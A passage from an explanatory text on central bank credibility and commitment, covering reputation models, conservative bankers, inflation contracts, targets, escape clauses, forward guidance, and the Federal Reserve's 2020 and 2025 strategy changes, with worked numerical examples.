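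Barro's version has two types of governor. A committed governor always delivers zero inflation. An opportunist shares the public's goals but can't bind himself, so he inflates whenever that looks like the best choice going forward. People see the inflation rate but not the governor's type. Once they see any inflation, they know he is an opportunist and expect the discretionary rate for the rest of his term.

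This example assumes the linear costs, a ten-year term, a one-in-eight chance that the governor is committed, and no discounting. The table is for a governor who has delivered zero inflation so far.

| Year | Chance that he is committed | Chance that an opportunist delivers zero this year | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 3/7 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
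| 10 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

For seven years the opportunist behaves like a committed governor. People learn nothing about him, but they expect zero inflation because they know that either type will deliver it. From year 8 he decides at random whether to inflate. If people were sure that he would inflate in year 8, a year of zero inflation would convince them that he was committed, and he could gain more by surprising them in year 9. If they were sure that he would hold out until year 10, he would do better to surprise them a year earlier. The probabilities in the table make him indifferent between the last three years, since his losses over those years add up to 4 whichever one he picks.

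The uncertain phase lasts three years however long the term is, so a governor with a thirty-year term would deliver zero inflation for twenty-seven years. Halving the chance that he is committed makes the uncertain phase one year longer. If that chance is one in a thousand, the phase lasts the whole ten-year term. But if the term is long enough, even a remote possibility that the governor is committed will lead an opportunist to deliver zero inflation for most of it.

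In years 8 to 10 the committed governor delivers zero inflation, but people doubt him and expect 1 percent. His loss is 2 each year, or 6 in total, against 4 for the opportunist. Backus and Driffill concluded that trying to bring inflation down may cause a recession because people don't yet believe in the attempt. Barro was puzzled that delivering zero inflation doesn't lower expected inflation during this phase. People grow more confident that the governor is committed, but they also know that an opportunist becomes more likely to inflate as the end approaches, and these effects cancel out.

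Central bankers don't decide by tossing coins, and Rogoff shows that the model doesn't need them to. If governors differ by degrees in how much they lose by breaking a promise, each would break it on a definite date, and only the public is uncertain. Rogoff considers other weaknesses more serious. The theory doesn't explain where the one chance in eight comes from. The result also depends on who the honest type is. If he simply dislikes inflation more than most and is free to choose, he may push prices down early in his term to prove it. John Vickers showed that an opportunist may decide this isn't worth copying, which reveals him at once. Rogoff also doubts that a governor's term is ever as isolated as the model assumes, since his conduct affects how far people trust his successor.

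King and Lu (2021) offer some empirical support for the general idea in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*. They find that American inflation from 1969 to 2005 is consistent with a model in which some policymakers can commit and others cannot, and the public gradually learns which kind it has. This doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as Stokey's suggestion that policymakers in the 1970s may have made mistakes.

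### What people can observe

So far we have assumed that people can tell whether the bank cheated. In practice, inflation also depends on events the bank doesn't control and on forecasts outsiders can't check. Rogoff describes a model by Matthew Canzoneri in which people respond by setting a threshold. If inflation exceeds it, they expect the discretionary rate for a while. With the right threshold, the bank aims for zero inflation, but bad luck sometimes pushes inflation above the threshold. People then lose trust in the bank even though they know it had no reason to cheat, because if they overlooked such cases, it would start cheating.

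Stokey uses this to explain why a central bank might choose a policy that outsiders can easily check. Her bank can either fix its exchange rate against a foreign currency or set the growth of the money supply. Anyone can see the exchange rate, so people detect a breach at once and never lose trust by mistake, but the country imports the foreign country's inflation. Money growth may be more closely tied to domestic inflation, but in her model people can't observe it directly. They have to infer it from the inflation rate, so they sometimes suspect a breach when there was none.

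Building on a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, Stokey finds that a bank able to commit should choose whichever instrument leaves inflation less exposed to shocks, while a bank that relies on its reputation should accept somewhat larger shocks in return for an instrument that everyone can see. For this reason, she suggests that a new central banker might start with a fixed exchange rate while trust is still fragile. Similarly, outsiders can reward or punish an AI developer for keeping or breaking its safety promises only if they can observe what it does.

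The bank may prefer secrecy. Rogoff illustrates an argument by Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer with a bank for which the benefit b is 0 in half of all years and 2 in the other half. If people know which kind of year it is, they expect 2 percent inflation whenever b is 2, so the bank can't surprise them, and the average loss is 1. If they don't know, they expect 1 percent every year. The bank can then surprise them when surprise is valuable, and the average loss falls to 0. Rogoff adds that secrecy helps a bank already stuck with high inflation, but is riskier for a bank that relies on its reputation for low inflation, because it causes more false alarms.

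Reputation also works less well if some governments ignore it. Stokey models a country in which the government each year is either far-sighted or myopic. A myopic government pays for any heavy spending by taxing capital as much as it needs to. Savers can't count on getting a far-sighted government, so a far-sighted one has to subsidise investment to keep them investing. The alternative is a simple legal cap on the capital tax, which does slightly worse than reputation if every government is far-sighted, because it can't adjust as precisely to unexpected spending. In her numerical example, the cap does better once the chance of a myopic government exceeds 40 percent.

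## Handing the decision to an independent central bank

Reputation holds a central bank to its promises only if the public watches and reacts in the right way, and no government can arrange that by law. But a government can choose who sets monetary policy and what penalty they face for causing inflation. Central bank independence is the legal and practical protection of interest-rate decisions from the elected government. It prevents a minister from cutting rates to create a boom before an election, but an independent bank that shared the public's aims would still produce the 2 percent inflation in the worked example. To get inflation below that, the people who run the bank need different aims from the public's, or a reason to act as if they had them.

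A simpler solution would be a law that permanently fixes inflation at zero. In the examples so far, no policy could do better, because the economy faced no unexpected shocks.

### What a rigid rule costs

Suppose the shock to output, u, averages zero and has a variance, V, of 16, so a typical shock moves output by about 4 percent. People set wages before the shock arrives, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it. If u is −4, the bank can let output fall by the full 4 percent, or it can limit the fall by raising inflation above what people expected.

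With L at 0.5 and k at 4, as before, a bank with discretion chooses

π = Lk − Lu/(1 + L) = 2 − u/3

The 2 is the inflation bias and the rest is the response to the shock. After a shock of −4, inflation is 3.33 percent and output is 2.67 percent below its sustainable level. Under a law that fixed inflation at zero, output would fall by the whole 4 percent. The best rule keeps the response and removes the bias, so that π = −u/3. The average loss over all possible shocks is then:

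- under discretion, 6 + V/6
- with zero inflation in every year, 4 + V/4
- under the best rule, 4 + V/6

With V at 16 these come to 8.67, 8 and 6.67. The rigid rule saves 2 by removing the bias and loses V/12 by ignoring shocks, so it beats discretion as long as V is below 24. For other values of L and k, the condition is

V < (1 + L)k²

The comparison is sensitive to k, the bank's desired output gap. If k were 2 instead of 4, the rigid rule would produce a smaller loss than discretion only if the variance were below 6. With a variance of 16, the loss would be 4.17 under discretion and 5 under the rigid rule.

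In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) derive the same comparison and add another difficulty. Their bank controls the growth of money, and inflation follows money growth only roughly. If that slippage has a variance of 4, a rule of constant money growth adds another 3 to the loss in the worked example, bringing it to 11. A bank with discretion that foresees the slippage can offset it without adding to the loss. Fischer similarly argues that when the amount of money people want to hold changes, the central bank can adjust the supply to match, and he sees no good reason to make everyone in the country adjust prices and wages instead.

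Legislators could in principle enact the best rule, π = −u/3, but they would have to define u in advance and check it afterwards, because a bank that wanted a boom could claim that a bad shock had just occurred. Flood and Isard doubt that anyone could define and check u for rare events. Nobody fully understood the oil shocks of the 1970s while they were happening. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, economists broadly agreed that central banks should supply cash, but nobody could say with much confidence how much to leave in the system once prices had settled at a lower level.

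### A banker who cares less about output

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) suggested that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on steady inflation relative to employment. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker. She has full discretion, and wage-setters can predict her choices because they know what she cares about.

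If the central banker's weight on output is λ instead of society's L, average inflation is λk and she raises inflation by λ/(1 + λ) for each point of a bad shock. With λ at 0.2, average inflation falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent, but she offsets only a sixth of each shock instead of a third.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −4 | Output gap after that shock | Expected loss |
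|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion, with society's own weight | 2 | 3.33 | −2.67 | 8.67 |
| Zero inflation in every year | 0 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| Banker with a weight of 0.2 on output | 0.8 | 1.47 | −3.33 | 7.32 |
| Best rule | 0 | 1.33 | −2.67 | 6.67 |

The best weight balances the two costs:

λk² = V(L − λ)/(1 + λ)³

The left side is the extra harm from average inflation when the banker's weight on output rises slightly. The right side is the gain from a better response to shocks. If she shares society's weight, the right side is zero, because she already responds to shocks as well as possible. Making her slightly more conservative therefore reduces average inflation while barely worsening her response to shocks. If she cares nothing about output, the left side is zero, and a little concern for output improves her response to shocks while adding hardly any harm from inflation. The best weight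 therefore always lies between zero and society's weight. Here it is about 0.19, which gives a loss of 7.3.

Larger shocks call for a less conservative banker. If the variance were 64, the best weight would be about 0.32. *Conservative central banks* (Hughes Hallett and Proske, 2018) applies Rogoff's model to a range of economies. It finds that the best banker is almost twice as conservative as society would have chosen to be, but that countries with volatile output should choose someone closer to the public's view.

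Rogoff had trouble publishing his case for an independent central bank. In Rogoff (2021), *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, he recalls that referees called such a bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. He answers that independence creates friction, and that enough friction amounts to a real constraint. A determined government can still repeal the law that makes the bank independent, and some have, but if repeal takes months, a minister cannot order a surprise boom next week. That delay matters because the people who set wages care mostly about what can happen before they next renegotiate.

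### Charging the banker for inflation

Rogoff's banker keeps inflation low but responds too weakly to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a suitable contract can avoid this tradeoff. The government appoints someone who shares the public's aims, leaves her free to set policy, and makes her pay a fixed amount for every point of inflation.

In the worked example the right charge is Lk, or 2 units of loss per point. She now minimises the public's loss plus 2π, which leads her to choose

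π = [L(k + πᵉ − u) − 2]/(1 + L) = (πᵉ − u)/3

People can work this out, so they expect zero inflation, the only expectation that is correct on average. Inflation is then −u/3, as under the best rule, and the expected loss is 6.67. After a shock of −4, the central banker accepts a charge of 2.67 because letting output fall further would be worse.

A flat charge on each point of inflation works because discretion makes each point seem less harmful than it is by the same amount, whatever the shock. The charge corrects this without changing how she responds to different shocks. A charge on the square of inflation would make her especially reluctant to inflate when a large shock warrants it, like Rogoff's banker. The flat charge also works when only she can see the shock, because it depends only on the inflation rate, and she couldn't reduce it by lying about the economy.

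The contract assumes that the central banker values her pay, or whatever the charge consists of, on the same scale as the state of the economy. It also pays her a bonus when prices fall. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, raises a more basic objection to his own proposal, which is that a government able to commit itself to enforcing the contract should also be able to commit itself to low inflation directly. He answers that a government can write the contract into an institution, which is harder to change than a policy. Requiring a public announcement makes the change somewhat harder, and requiring more than a simple majority makes it harder still.

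He also describes a version that a government might be more willing to enforce, in which it dismisses the banker if inflation exceeds a critical level. After a surprise boom, ministers may be privately glad that she inflated, but they will still want low inflation from her successor, and they can easily replace her if other candidates are available.

The contract works only if the banker shares the public's trade-off between inflation and output. A flat charge on someone who already cares more about inflation would make her too strict, and correcting that requires a more complicated contract. Friedman, commenting on a draft of Fischer's survey, suggested that central bankers cared most about avoiding accountability and achieving prestige. If he was right, a contract that adds a small charge to otherwise public-spirited motives is based on a mistaken view of what motivates them.

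### A target below the inflation one wants

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached the same result without pay. An inflation target is a published numerical goal for inflation for which the central bank answers. Suppose the government gives the bank a target, T, and the bank minimises

½[(π − T)² + L(x − k)²]

The bank still wants more output than the economy can sustain, so on average it overshoots the target by Lk, or 2 points. To get zero inflation on average, the government sets the target at −2. This works because, with T at −2, the first term of the bank's loss expands to ½π² + 2π + 2. Apart from the constant, that is the public's own loss from inflation plus Walsh's charge of 2 per point. The bank responds to shocks as it should, and the public's expected loss is again 6.67.

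If the public wanted 2 percent inflation, the target would be zero and the bank would deliver 2 percent on average. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that the targets may not be fully credible, but he thinks they are still useful and much easier to implement than contracts. A government that wants its announcements believed may still dislike publishing a target that everybody expects the bank to miss.

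The target and the contract also stop being equivalent in more complex conditions. Svensson finds that if a slump this year also lowers output next year, the target must change with the state of the economy, and inflation still varies more than it should. Combining a changing target with a conservative banker restores the best result. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* finds that both designs can remove the average bias, but uncertainty about the banker's preferences makes inflation vary considerably more under a target, which favors the contract.

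A fixed charge or a fixed target can't remove a bias that changes from year to year. Suppose people learn of a shock of −4 before they set wages. They expect the bank to inflate in response, so its inflation surprises no one and doesn't raise output. The bias that year is 4 points instead of 2, and a charge of 2 removes only half of it. In these circumstances, *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (1997) finds that a conservative banker is worth having if the government can't adjust her contract or target to each situation.

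### Rules with exceptions

Flood and Isard start with a rule simple enough for anyone to check, such as zero inflation. They add an escape clause, a stated condition under which the bank may set the rule aside, usually with a penalty. The bank follows the rule in normal times and uses its judgement after a large and poorly understood shock. The penalty might be tough questioning by legislators or a smaller bonus. It has to be large enough to discourage routine use of the clause but small enough that the bank can still act in an emergency.

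For example, suppose that every shock between −6.93 and 6.93 is equally likely, which gives the same variance of 16. Flood and Isard's formulas imply that the bank should follow the zero-inflation rule for shocks smaller than about 4.5 in either direction, which is about 65 percent of the time. People allow for the exceptions and expect inflation of about 0.5 percent. The average loss is 7.6, lower than under discretion (8.67) or the rigid rule (8). With shocks spread evenly, some escape clause is worthwhile whenever the largest possible shock exceeds k.

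With a single fixed penalty for overriding the rule, the bank here would override it only in slumps, whereas Flood and Isard assume that a suitable penalty will make it do so after large shocks in either direction. A favorable shock of 4.5 lifts output to roughly where the bank wants it, so the bank wouldn't want to override the rule, even though the best response is to bring inflation below zero. The best escape clause of this kind gives a loss of about 7.7, which still beats the rigid rule, but by a smaller margin. Expected overrides also raise expected inflation, which makes the rule more painful to follow and overrides more tempting.

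Flood and Isard stress that their argument doesn't support announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously, which they thought some countries had done. In the decade or so before they wrote, central banks had published ranges instead of single numbers for money growth, switched between measures of money, and aimed at several measures that they couldn't easily control independently. Flood and Isard wanted a precise rule and a definition of abnormal circumstances. They would not appoint Rogoff's conservative banker to run it, because the rule already restrains inflation and the judgement about when to break it should reflect the public's preferences. *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy* (Flood and Isard, 1989) extends the result to a rule that already responds to some shocks.

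Susanne Lohmann (1992) added an exception to the conservative-banker arrangement. The government can overrule the banker, but it is penalized if it does. Walsh summarizes the effect as a better trade-off between the inflation bias and stabilisation. Most of the improvement comes from the threat of an override. Suppose a banker with a weight of 0.2 faces a shock of −12, three times the typical size. Left alone, she would allow 2.8 percent inflation, and output would fall 10 percent below its sustainable level. The government, with society's weight, would prefer inflation of 5.6 percent, which would reduce the loss by 5.9.

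If the government faced a penalty of 3 for overruling her, it would overrule her. She can prevent this by raising inflation to 3.6 percent, which reduces the government's gain from overruling her to 3, no more than the penalty. She prefers 3.6 percent to the 5.6 percent the government would set, so she gives way in part and keeps her job. With this penalty, she needs to give way only after a shock worse than about −7, so people expect almost the same average inflation as if she could never be overruled. A higher penalty protects her more but makes policy less flexible. With no penalty, the government would in effect set inflation itself, and the full inflation bias would return.

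### A cap on inflation

Lawmakers may not know when an exception is justified, because the bank may have information about the economy that outsiders can't verify. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, ask how much freedom to give such a bank. In their model, the bank and everyone in the public share the same aims. Society wants the bank to use what it knows, but also has to stop it from using that knowledge as an excuse for surprise inflation.

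The solution can be as simple as a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The law doesn't need to set a minimum, because the bank is only ever tempted to push inflation up. The cap should be tighter when that temptation is stronger and looser when the bank's private information matters more. If the temptation is severe and the information unimportant, the bank should have no discretion at all.

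In the worked example, with shocks again spread evenly up to 6.93, a cap of about 0.75 percent gives an average loss of about 7.6. The bank is at the cap roughly two-thirds of the time, and below it when output is strong. The cap therefore lets the bank respond to good shocks, whereas an escape clause used only in slumps lets it respond to bad ones. The similarity of their losses depends on the numbers in this example. The escape clause would be more useful in an economy where most shocks were mild and a few were disastrous.

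A lawmaker can write a cap on inflation into law without measuring the shock, judging the banker's character or tying her pay to inflation. This makes a cap useful in a country where nobody would agree to cut a public official's pay because of inflation. Matthew Canzoneri had earlier proposed a different limit that also doesn't require measuring the shock. The bank must achieve a given average inflation rate over several years but can choose when to run above or below it.

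### New Zealand's contract with its governor

The real arrangement closest to Walsh's contract was New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which took effect in February 1990 with the support of both major parties. It made keeping prices stable the bank's primary function, whereas the previous law, from 1964, had required the bank to promote economic growth, social welfare, trade, full employment and stable prices.

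The Act required the governor and the finance minister to agree on a target in writing and publish it. These Policy Targets Agreements defined price stability as consumer price inflation between 0 and 2 percent. The governor was personally responsible for meeting the target, unlike in the United States, where a committee makes the decisions. The government could dismiss the governor for missing the target, but he otherwise ran monetary policy without direct interference. The minister could change the target with the governor's agreement, but only in public.

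The agreements also listed circumstances in which inflation could leave the range, including changes in import and export prices, changes in indirect taxes and government levies, natural disasters, and a large loss of livestock to disease. Walsh observes that all of these affect supply, which fits the model. If households spend less, output and inflation both fall, and a cut in interest rates helps with both. But a livestock epidemic, for example, raises prices while reducing output, so the governor has to choose which to stabilize, and a rigid inflation target would force him to make the slump worse.

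New Zealand's system differed from the theoretical contract. The governor could be dismissed for missing a target range, whereas Walsh's banker pays a little more for each extra point of inflation, and the government decided whether a miss was excusable. Walsh judged in 1995 that the system was well designed but had not yet really been tested. He was less satisfied with the reforms in Europe, where governments preparing for a common currency had concentrated on freeing central banks from political control and, he thought, had paid too little attention to how those banks would answer for their results.

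### Who chooses the goal

New Zealand's governor had what Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer called instrument independence, meaning he could set policy as he judged best to reach a given goal. He had little goal independence, the freedom to choose the goal, since he had to agree on it with the minister. The theory of contracts supports this division because the public's aims have to shape policy somehow, and under a contract they do so through the terms the government sets.

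Walsh offers a further reason not to let the bank choose its own goal. Rogoff showed that society does better with a banker who is more conservative than itself. By the same logic, that banker would do better by her own standards with someone more conservative still. In the worked example, a banker with a weight of 0.2 on output would prefer to hand over to one with a weight of about 0.09, who would in turn prefer one with about 0.04. A banker free to choose the measure of her own performance ends up putting zero weight on output, however much the public cares about jobs. Walsh suggests this may help explain why central bankers were increasingly asking for mandates limited to inflation.

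Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called the practical compromise between a rule and full discretion "constrained discretion". *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* quotes Bernanke's 2003 definition, in which policymakers have "considerable leeway in responding to economic shocks", financial disturbances and other unforeseen developments, but a strong commitment to low and stable inflation limits that leeway. The phrase fits inflation targeting as many countries have practised it since the 1990s. It leaves open how strong the commitment is and who enforces it, so a bank could claim to meet the definition without a contract, a cap or a governor at risk of dismissal.

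The designs differ in how they trade credibility against flexibility. A bank gains credibility by giving up options, some of which would have been useful. Fischer sees the legal system as a way of choosing how hard it is to change a policy. A central bank can change interest rates easily, changing a tax law takes more effort, and changing a constitution takes more still. He thought it unwise to put a monetary rule in the US constitution, since the economics profession had completely failed to foresee how much exchange rates would move once governments stopped fixing them.

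Rogoff believes that the trade-off is unavoidable in any realistic model, and that central banks forgot this when inflation was low. He thinks the recession after the 2008 financial crisis was deeper and longer partly because they did not invoke an escape clause quickly. This is his interpretation, and his own theory emphasizes the value of flexibility. Even so, a central banker who sets aside an inflation target in a crisis has to persuade people that she will return to it afterwards, and they have only her word for it.

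## Why promises about future interest rates are hard to keep

A conservative banker, Walsh's contract and Svensson's low target are all meant mainly to reduce the inflation bias, which arises because the bank wants more output than the economy can sustain. Alan Blinder, an economist who had served on the Federal Reserve Board, doubted that real central banks want this. *The Science of Monetary Policy* (Clarida, Galí and Gertler, 1999) reports his view that nobody at the Fed was pressing for it. If he is right, k in the worked example is zero. The paper showed that even then the bank would gain from being able to bind itself, because firms consider next year's prices when they set today's.

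### How next year's inflation affects this year's

In the New Keynesian model, which economists now use widely to study monetary policy, a firm can change its price only now and then. A common simplification gives every firm the same fixed chance of doing so each quarter. If the chance is one in four, prices last a year on average. A firm that resets its price today therefore has to consider its costs and its rivals' prices until it can next change it. For the economy as a whole, this gives

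π₁ = qπᵉ₂ + sx₁ + e₁

Here π₁ is this year's inflation, πᵉ₂ is the inflation people now expect next year, and x₁ is this year's output gap. As before, q is the discount factor, and s measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation. The term e₁ is a cost shock, which raises inflation without a boom in demand, such as a rise in wages beyond what the labor market would normally produce.

In the earlier models, inflation depended on what people had expected when they set their wages, which the bank could no longer change by the time it acted. Here inflation depends on what people now expect inflation to be next year, which the bank may still be able to influence. Next year's inflation depends in turn on expectations for the year after, so a promise about policy several years ahead can affect prices now.

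Households and firms decide how much to spend based partly on the real interest rates they expect over many years. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Central banks try to influence these expectations, and therefore spending, through forward guidance, meaning public statements about how they expect to set interest rates.

### Staying tight after a cost shock

Suppose a cost shock of 5.5 hits in year 1 and is gone by year 2, and everyone expects inflation and the output gap to be zero from year 3 on. Let q and s both be 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The weight on output, L, is 0.5 as before, and k is zero.

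A central bank with discretion will have no reason to depart from zero inflation and a zero output gap in year 2, and people know this, so in year 1 it can only trade inflation against lost output. It raises interest rates until output is 3.67 percent below its sustainable level, which leaves inflation at 1.83 percent.

Now suppose the bank promises to keep interest rates high enough in year 2 to hold output 1 percent below its sustainable level, and people believe it. They expect prices to fall by 1 percent in year 2. (If the bank's target were 2 percent, they would expect inflation of 1 percent instead.) Firms therefore raise their prices less in year 1, so the bank can have both lower inflation and a milder slump that year.

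| Case | Inflation, year 1 | Output gap, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 | Output gap, year 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 1.83 | −3.67 | 0 | 0 | 5.04 |
| The bank promises to stay tight and does | 1.5 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 4.13 |
| The bank promises to stay tight, then doesn't | 1.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3.38 |

The promise helps because the loss depends on the squares of the misses, so small misses add very little to it. Promising a tenth of a point of deflation in year 2 would add less than 0.01 to that year's loss and reduce the loss in year 1, when inflation is already high, by 0.18. Each further increase in the promise helps less, and a promise of 1 percent is the best the bank can do here.

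When year 2 arrives, the cost shock has passed and firms have already set their year 1 prices. Keeping policy tight would now add a loss of 0.75 with no benefit, so the bank would rather cut interest rates and return both inflation and the output gap to zero. Firms expect this, so without some form of commitment they don't believe the promise, and the result is the outcome in the first row. Economists call this shortcoming of discretion stabilization bias.

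Rogoff's conservative banker solves only part of this problem. If half of each cost shock persists into the following year, a bank that commits to respond to shocks in a fixed proportion gets about twice as much disinflation for each point of lost output as a bank with discretion. Clarida and colleagues find that a discretionary banker would choose the best such response if she put half as much weight on output, so a government could get the same result by appointing her. But if the shock lasts only a year, as in the example, she would break the promise in year 2 like anyone else, because once the shock is gone she too prefers zero inflation and a zero gap.

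### Woodford's timeless perspective

Under discretion, the bank in the example sets the output gap at −2 times inflation. Clarida and colleagues show that under the best plan, it makes the *change* in the gap equal to −2 times inflation. In year 1 the gap goes from 0 to −3 while inflation is 1.5, and in year 2 it goes from −3 to −1 while inflation is −1. The bank has to take last year's slump into account and end it only gradually, even though the shock that justified it is over.

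The best plan makes an exception for its own first year. People formed their earlier expectations before the plan existed, so in that year the bank can ignore any slump it inherits and act as it would under discretion. But if the bank draws up a new plan every year, every year is a first year, and it never carries out the later years of any plan. The economist Michael Woodford proposed that the bank drop the exception and follow the rule it would have wanted to adopt long ago, an approach he called the timeless perspective. The bank then applies the same formula every year, so its plan no longer has a first-year exception that it could use again by starting over.

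This makes the plan coherent but not binding. According to *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?*, Woodford meant his rule to overcome the lack of credibility in ordinary commitment plans. Yet in year 2 of the example, a bank following the rule still faces a loss of 0.75 that it could avoid by breaking the rule. A bank that already wants to keep its word can use the timeless perspective to decide which promise to keep, but its reason to keep that promise has to come from elsewhere, such as the reputation it would lose by breaking it.

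The timeless rule can also do worse than discretion. If the bank adopts it in year 2, having made no promise in year 1, it would have to hold output about 1.2 percent below its sustainable level to prolong a slump that nobody had expected to continue, and it would gain nothing from doing so. Dennis (2001), in *Pre-commitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty*, found that timeless policies are not unique and can do worse than discretion. In the calculations in *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models*, however, the timeless rule did at least as well as discretion on average in every case examined. The two findings are compatible, since a rule can be better on average and still be a poor choice for a bank that starts from an unfavorable position.

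### The opposite promise when interest rates are zero

After a cost shock, a central bank wants people to believe it will be strict later, but when interest rates have fallen to zero, it wants them to believe it will be lenient. Krugman (1998), in *It's Baaack*, made the argument about zero rates using Japan, where short-term interest rates had been below 1 percent for several years while the economy stagnated. Nobody will lend at a rate much below zero when they could hold cash, so the Bank of Japan had little room left to cut rates. Creating more money didn't help, because people held it in place of bonds that paid almost nothing.

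Krugman pointed out that the usual claim that more money raises prices applies to an increase people expect to last. If the central bank has a reputation for keeping prices stable, people assume it will withdraw the money as soon as prices start to rise. Its credibility can therefore prevent it from raising prices. To raise them, Krugman wrote, the bank has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible", meaning that it should seek a higher price level in the future.

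One change to the example shows this. Suppose that instead of a cost shock, there is a collapse in spending, and the economy needs a real interest rate of −4 percent in year 1 to keep output at its sustainable level. Year 1 output falls by 1 percent for each percentage point the real rate is above −4 percent, and rises by 1 percent for each percent of extra output that people expect in year 2. By year 2 the economy has recovered.

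The bank cuts its interest rate to zero. If people expect zero inflation and no boom in year 2, the real rate is zero, output is 4 percent below its sustainable level, and prices fall by 4 percent. The loss is 12. If people instead expect the bank to allow 1 percent inflation and a 1 percent boom in year 2, the real rate falls to −1 percent, and people spend more because they expect the boom. Output is only 2 percent below its sustainable level, and prices fall by 1 percent. The loss is 2.25, including the loss from the boom in year 2.

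But in year 2 the bank could avoid that loss, again 0.75, by raising interest rates to their normal level straight away. The bank is therefore tempted to be too strict, and if people foresee this, its promise does nothing to soften the slump. Eggertsson (2006), in *The Deflation Bias and Committing to Being Irresponsible*, calls this the deflation bias. In his model, it arises when a government cannot commit to future policy, demand falls sharply, and its only tool is buying short-term bonds with new money.

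Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, estimated how much such a promise could help. In their simulation, the real interest rate the economy needs drops from 4 percent to −2 percent, and each quarter it has a one in ten chance of returning to normal. A central bank that aims for zero inflation whenever it can ends up with output 14 percent below its sustainable level and prices falling at 10 percent a year. A permanent target of 2 percent would prevent the slump, but inflation would then stay at 2 percent in good times too.

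The best policy in their model is to hold the interest rate at zero for longer than conditions seem to require. If the bad period lasts fifteen quarters, a central bank that considers only future conditions raises the rate to 4 percent as soon as the period ends. Under the best plan, the bank waits another five quarters, and because people know it will wait, the slump and the deflation are largely prevented. The price level ends up only slightly higher than before. The model is simple and assumes that everyone believes the promise, so its results are better evidence of how the promise works than of how large its effect would be in practice.

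In 1999 an official at the Bank of Japan argued that a 2 percent inflation target wouldn't be credible because the bank had no way to hit it. Eggertsson and Woodford answer that a promise about interest rates avoids this problem, since a central bank can certainly keep its rate low later on and people can doubt only whether it will. They recommend that the bank announce a target path for the price level and raise the target when prices fall short of it, so that the public can see how far the bank is from raising rates. They also advise adopting this policy before rates reach zero, because while the rate is stuck there, people see only a zero rate and another missed target, which is little evidence that the bank means what it says.

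### The Federal Reserve's promise of 2020

The Fed's interest rate stayed near zero for seven years after late 2008, and inflation often ran below its 2 percent target. Officials feared that even a mild recession would bring the rate back to zero. If inflation fell below 2 percent in every slump and only returned to 2 percent in between, it would average less than 2 percent. Expected inflation might then drift down, which would raise real interest rates just when the Fed could not cut its own rate. According to an account from the Mercatus Center, a research center in Virginia, the rationale for the new strategy came from Krugman and others who had worked at Princeton, including Eggertsson and Woodford.

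On August 27, 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it would seek inflation that "averages 2 percent over time". After periods of inflation persistently below 2 percent, it would "likely aim to achieve inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time". It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than "deviations", which suggested that it would no longer raise rates just because unemployment was very low.

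The wording left the Fed a lot of discretion. The Fed didn't specify how many years the average would cover or when it would start. Five years of 1.5 percent inflation leave prices about 2.5 percent lower than they would have been at 2 percent. The Fed could make that up with five years of 2.5 percent inflation or about two and a half years of 3 percent. If it started the average in 2020, it would have nothing to make up. The Fed also said what it would do after inflation had been too low, but not after it had been too high.

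The Fed's later statements were firmer. At a press conference that September, Fed chair Jerome Powell left out "likely" and said that the Fed "will aim" for inflation moderately above 2 percent (Rev, 2020). The policy statement of December 2020 used the same words and added that the Fed expected to keep policy supportive until it had achieved these outcomes (Mortgage News Daily, 2020). The Fed's interest rate was then between 0 and 0.25 percent. This was roughly the kind of forward guidance Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended, but it lacked a target path that would show when the Fed had done enough.

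Then inflation rose to its highest level in 40 years. Powell (2025) writes in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that the Fed, like most other central banks and private forecasters, believed until the end of 2021 that inflation would subside without a sharp rise in interest rates. When this proved wrong, the Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. Inflation fell a long way without the painful rise in unemployment that had accompanied earlier efforts to reduce it. Powell attributes this partly to the end of supply disruptions and partly to stable long-term inflation expectations.

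These events did not test the promise in the way the theory describes. In the theory, the Fed would be tempted to raise rates too early, with inflation just above 2 percent and the recovery complete. Instead, inflation rose past any level the Fed could have meant by "moderately", and the Fed had to decide how quickly to abandon low rates. Part of the problem was now a cost shock, after which the useful promise is to keep policy tight, but the Fed had just spent months promising to keep it loose.

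It is harder to say whether the promise itself delayed the Fed's response. Powell, who was defending his own institution's record, blames the forecast, though he concedes that the strategy's focus on very low interest rates may have complicated the Fed's communications about high inflation. Standard interest-rate formulas implied earlier increases, but the mistaken forecast alone could explain the delay, since most other central banks made the same error.

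### The 2025 revision

In August 2025 the Fed removed the make-up promise. Powell said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant", because the inflation that followed was neither deliberate nor moderate. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* keeps the 2 percent goal but no longer mentions averages. It says the Fed is ready to "act forcefully" to keep long-term expectations in line with that goal. The Fed also dropped the word "shortfalls", because some people had taken it as a commitment never to raise rates before inflation appeared. It still plans to review its strategy about every five years.

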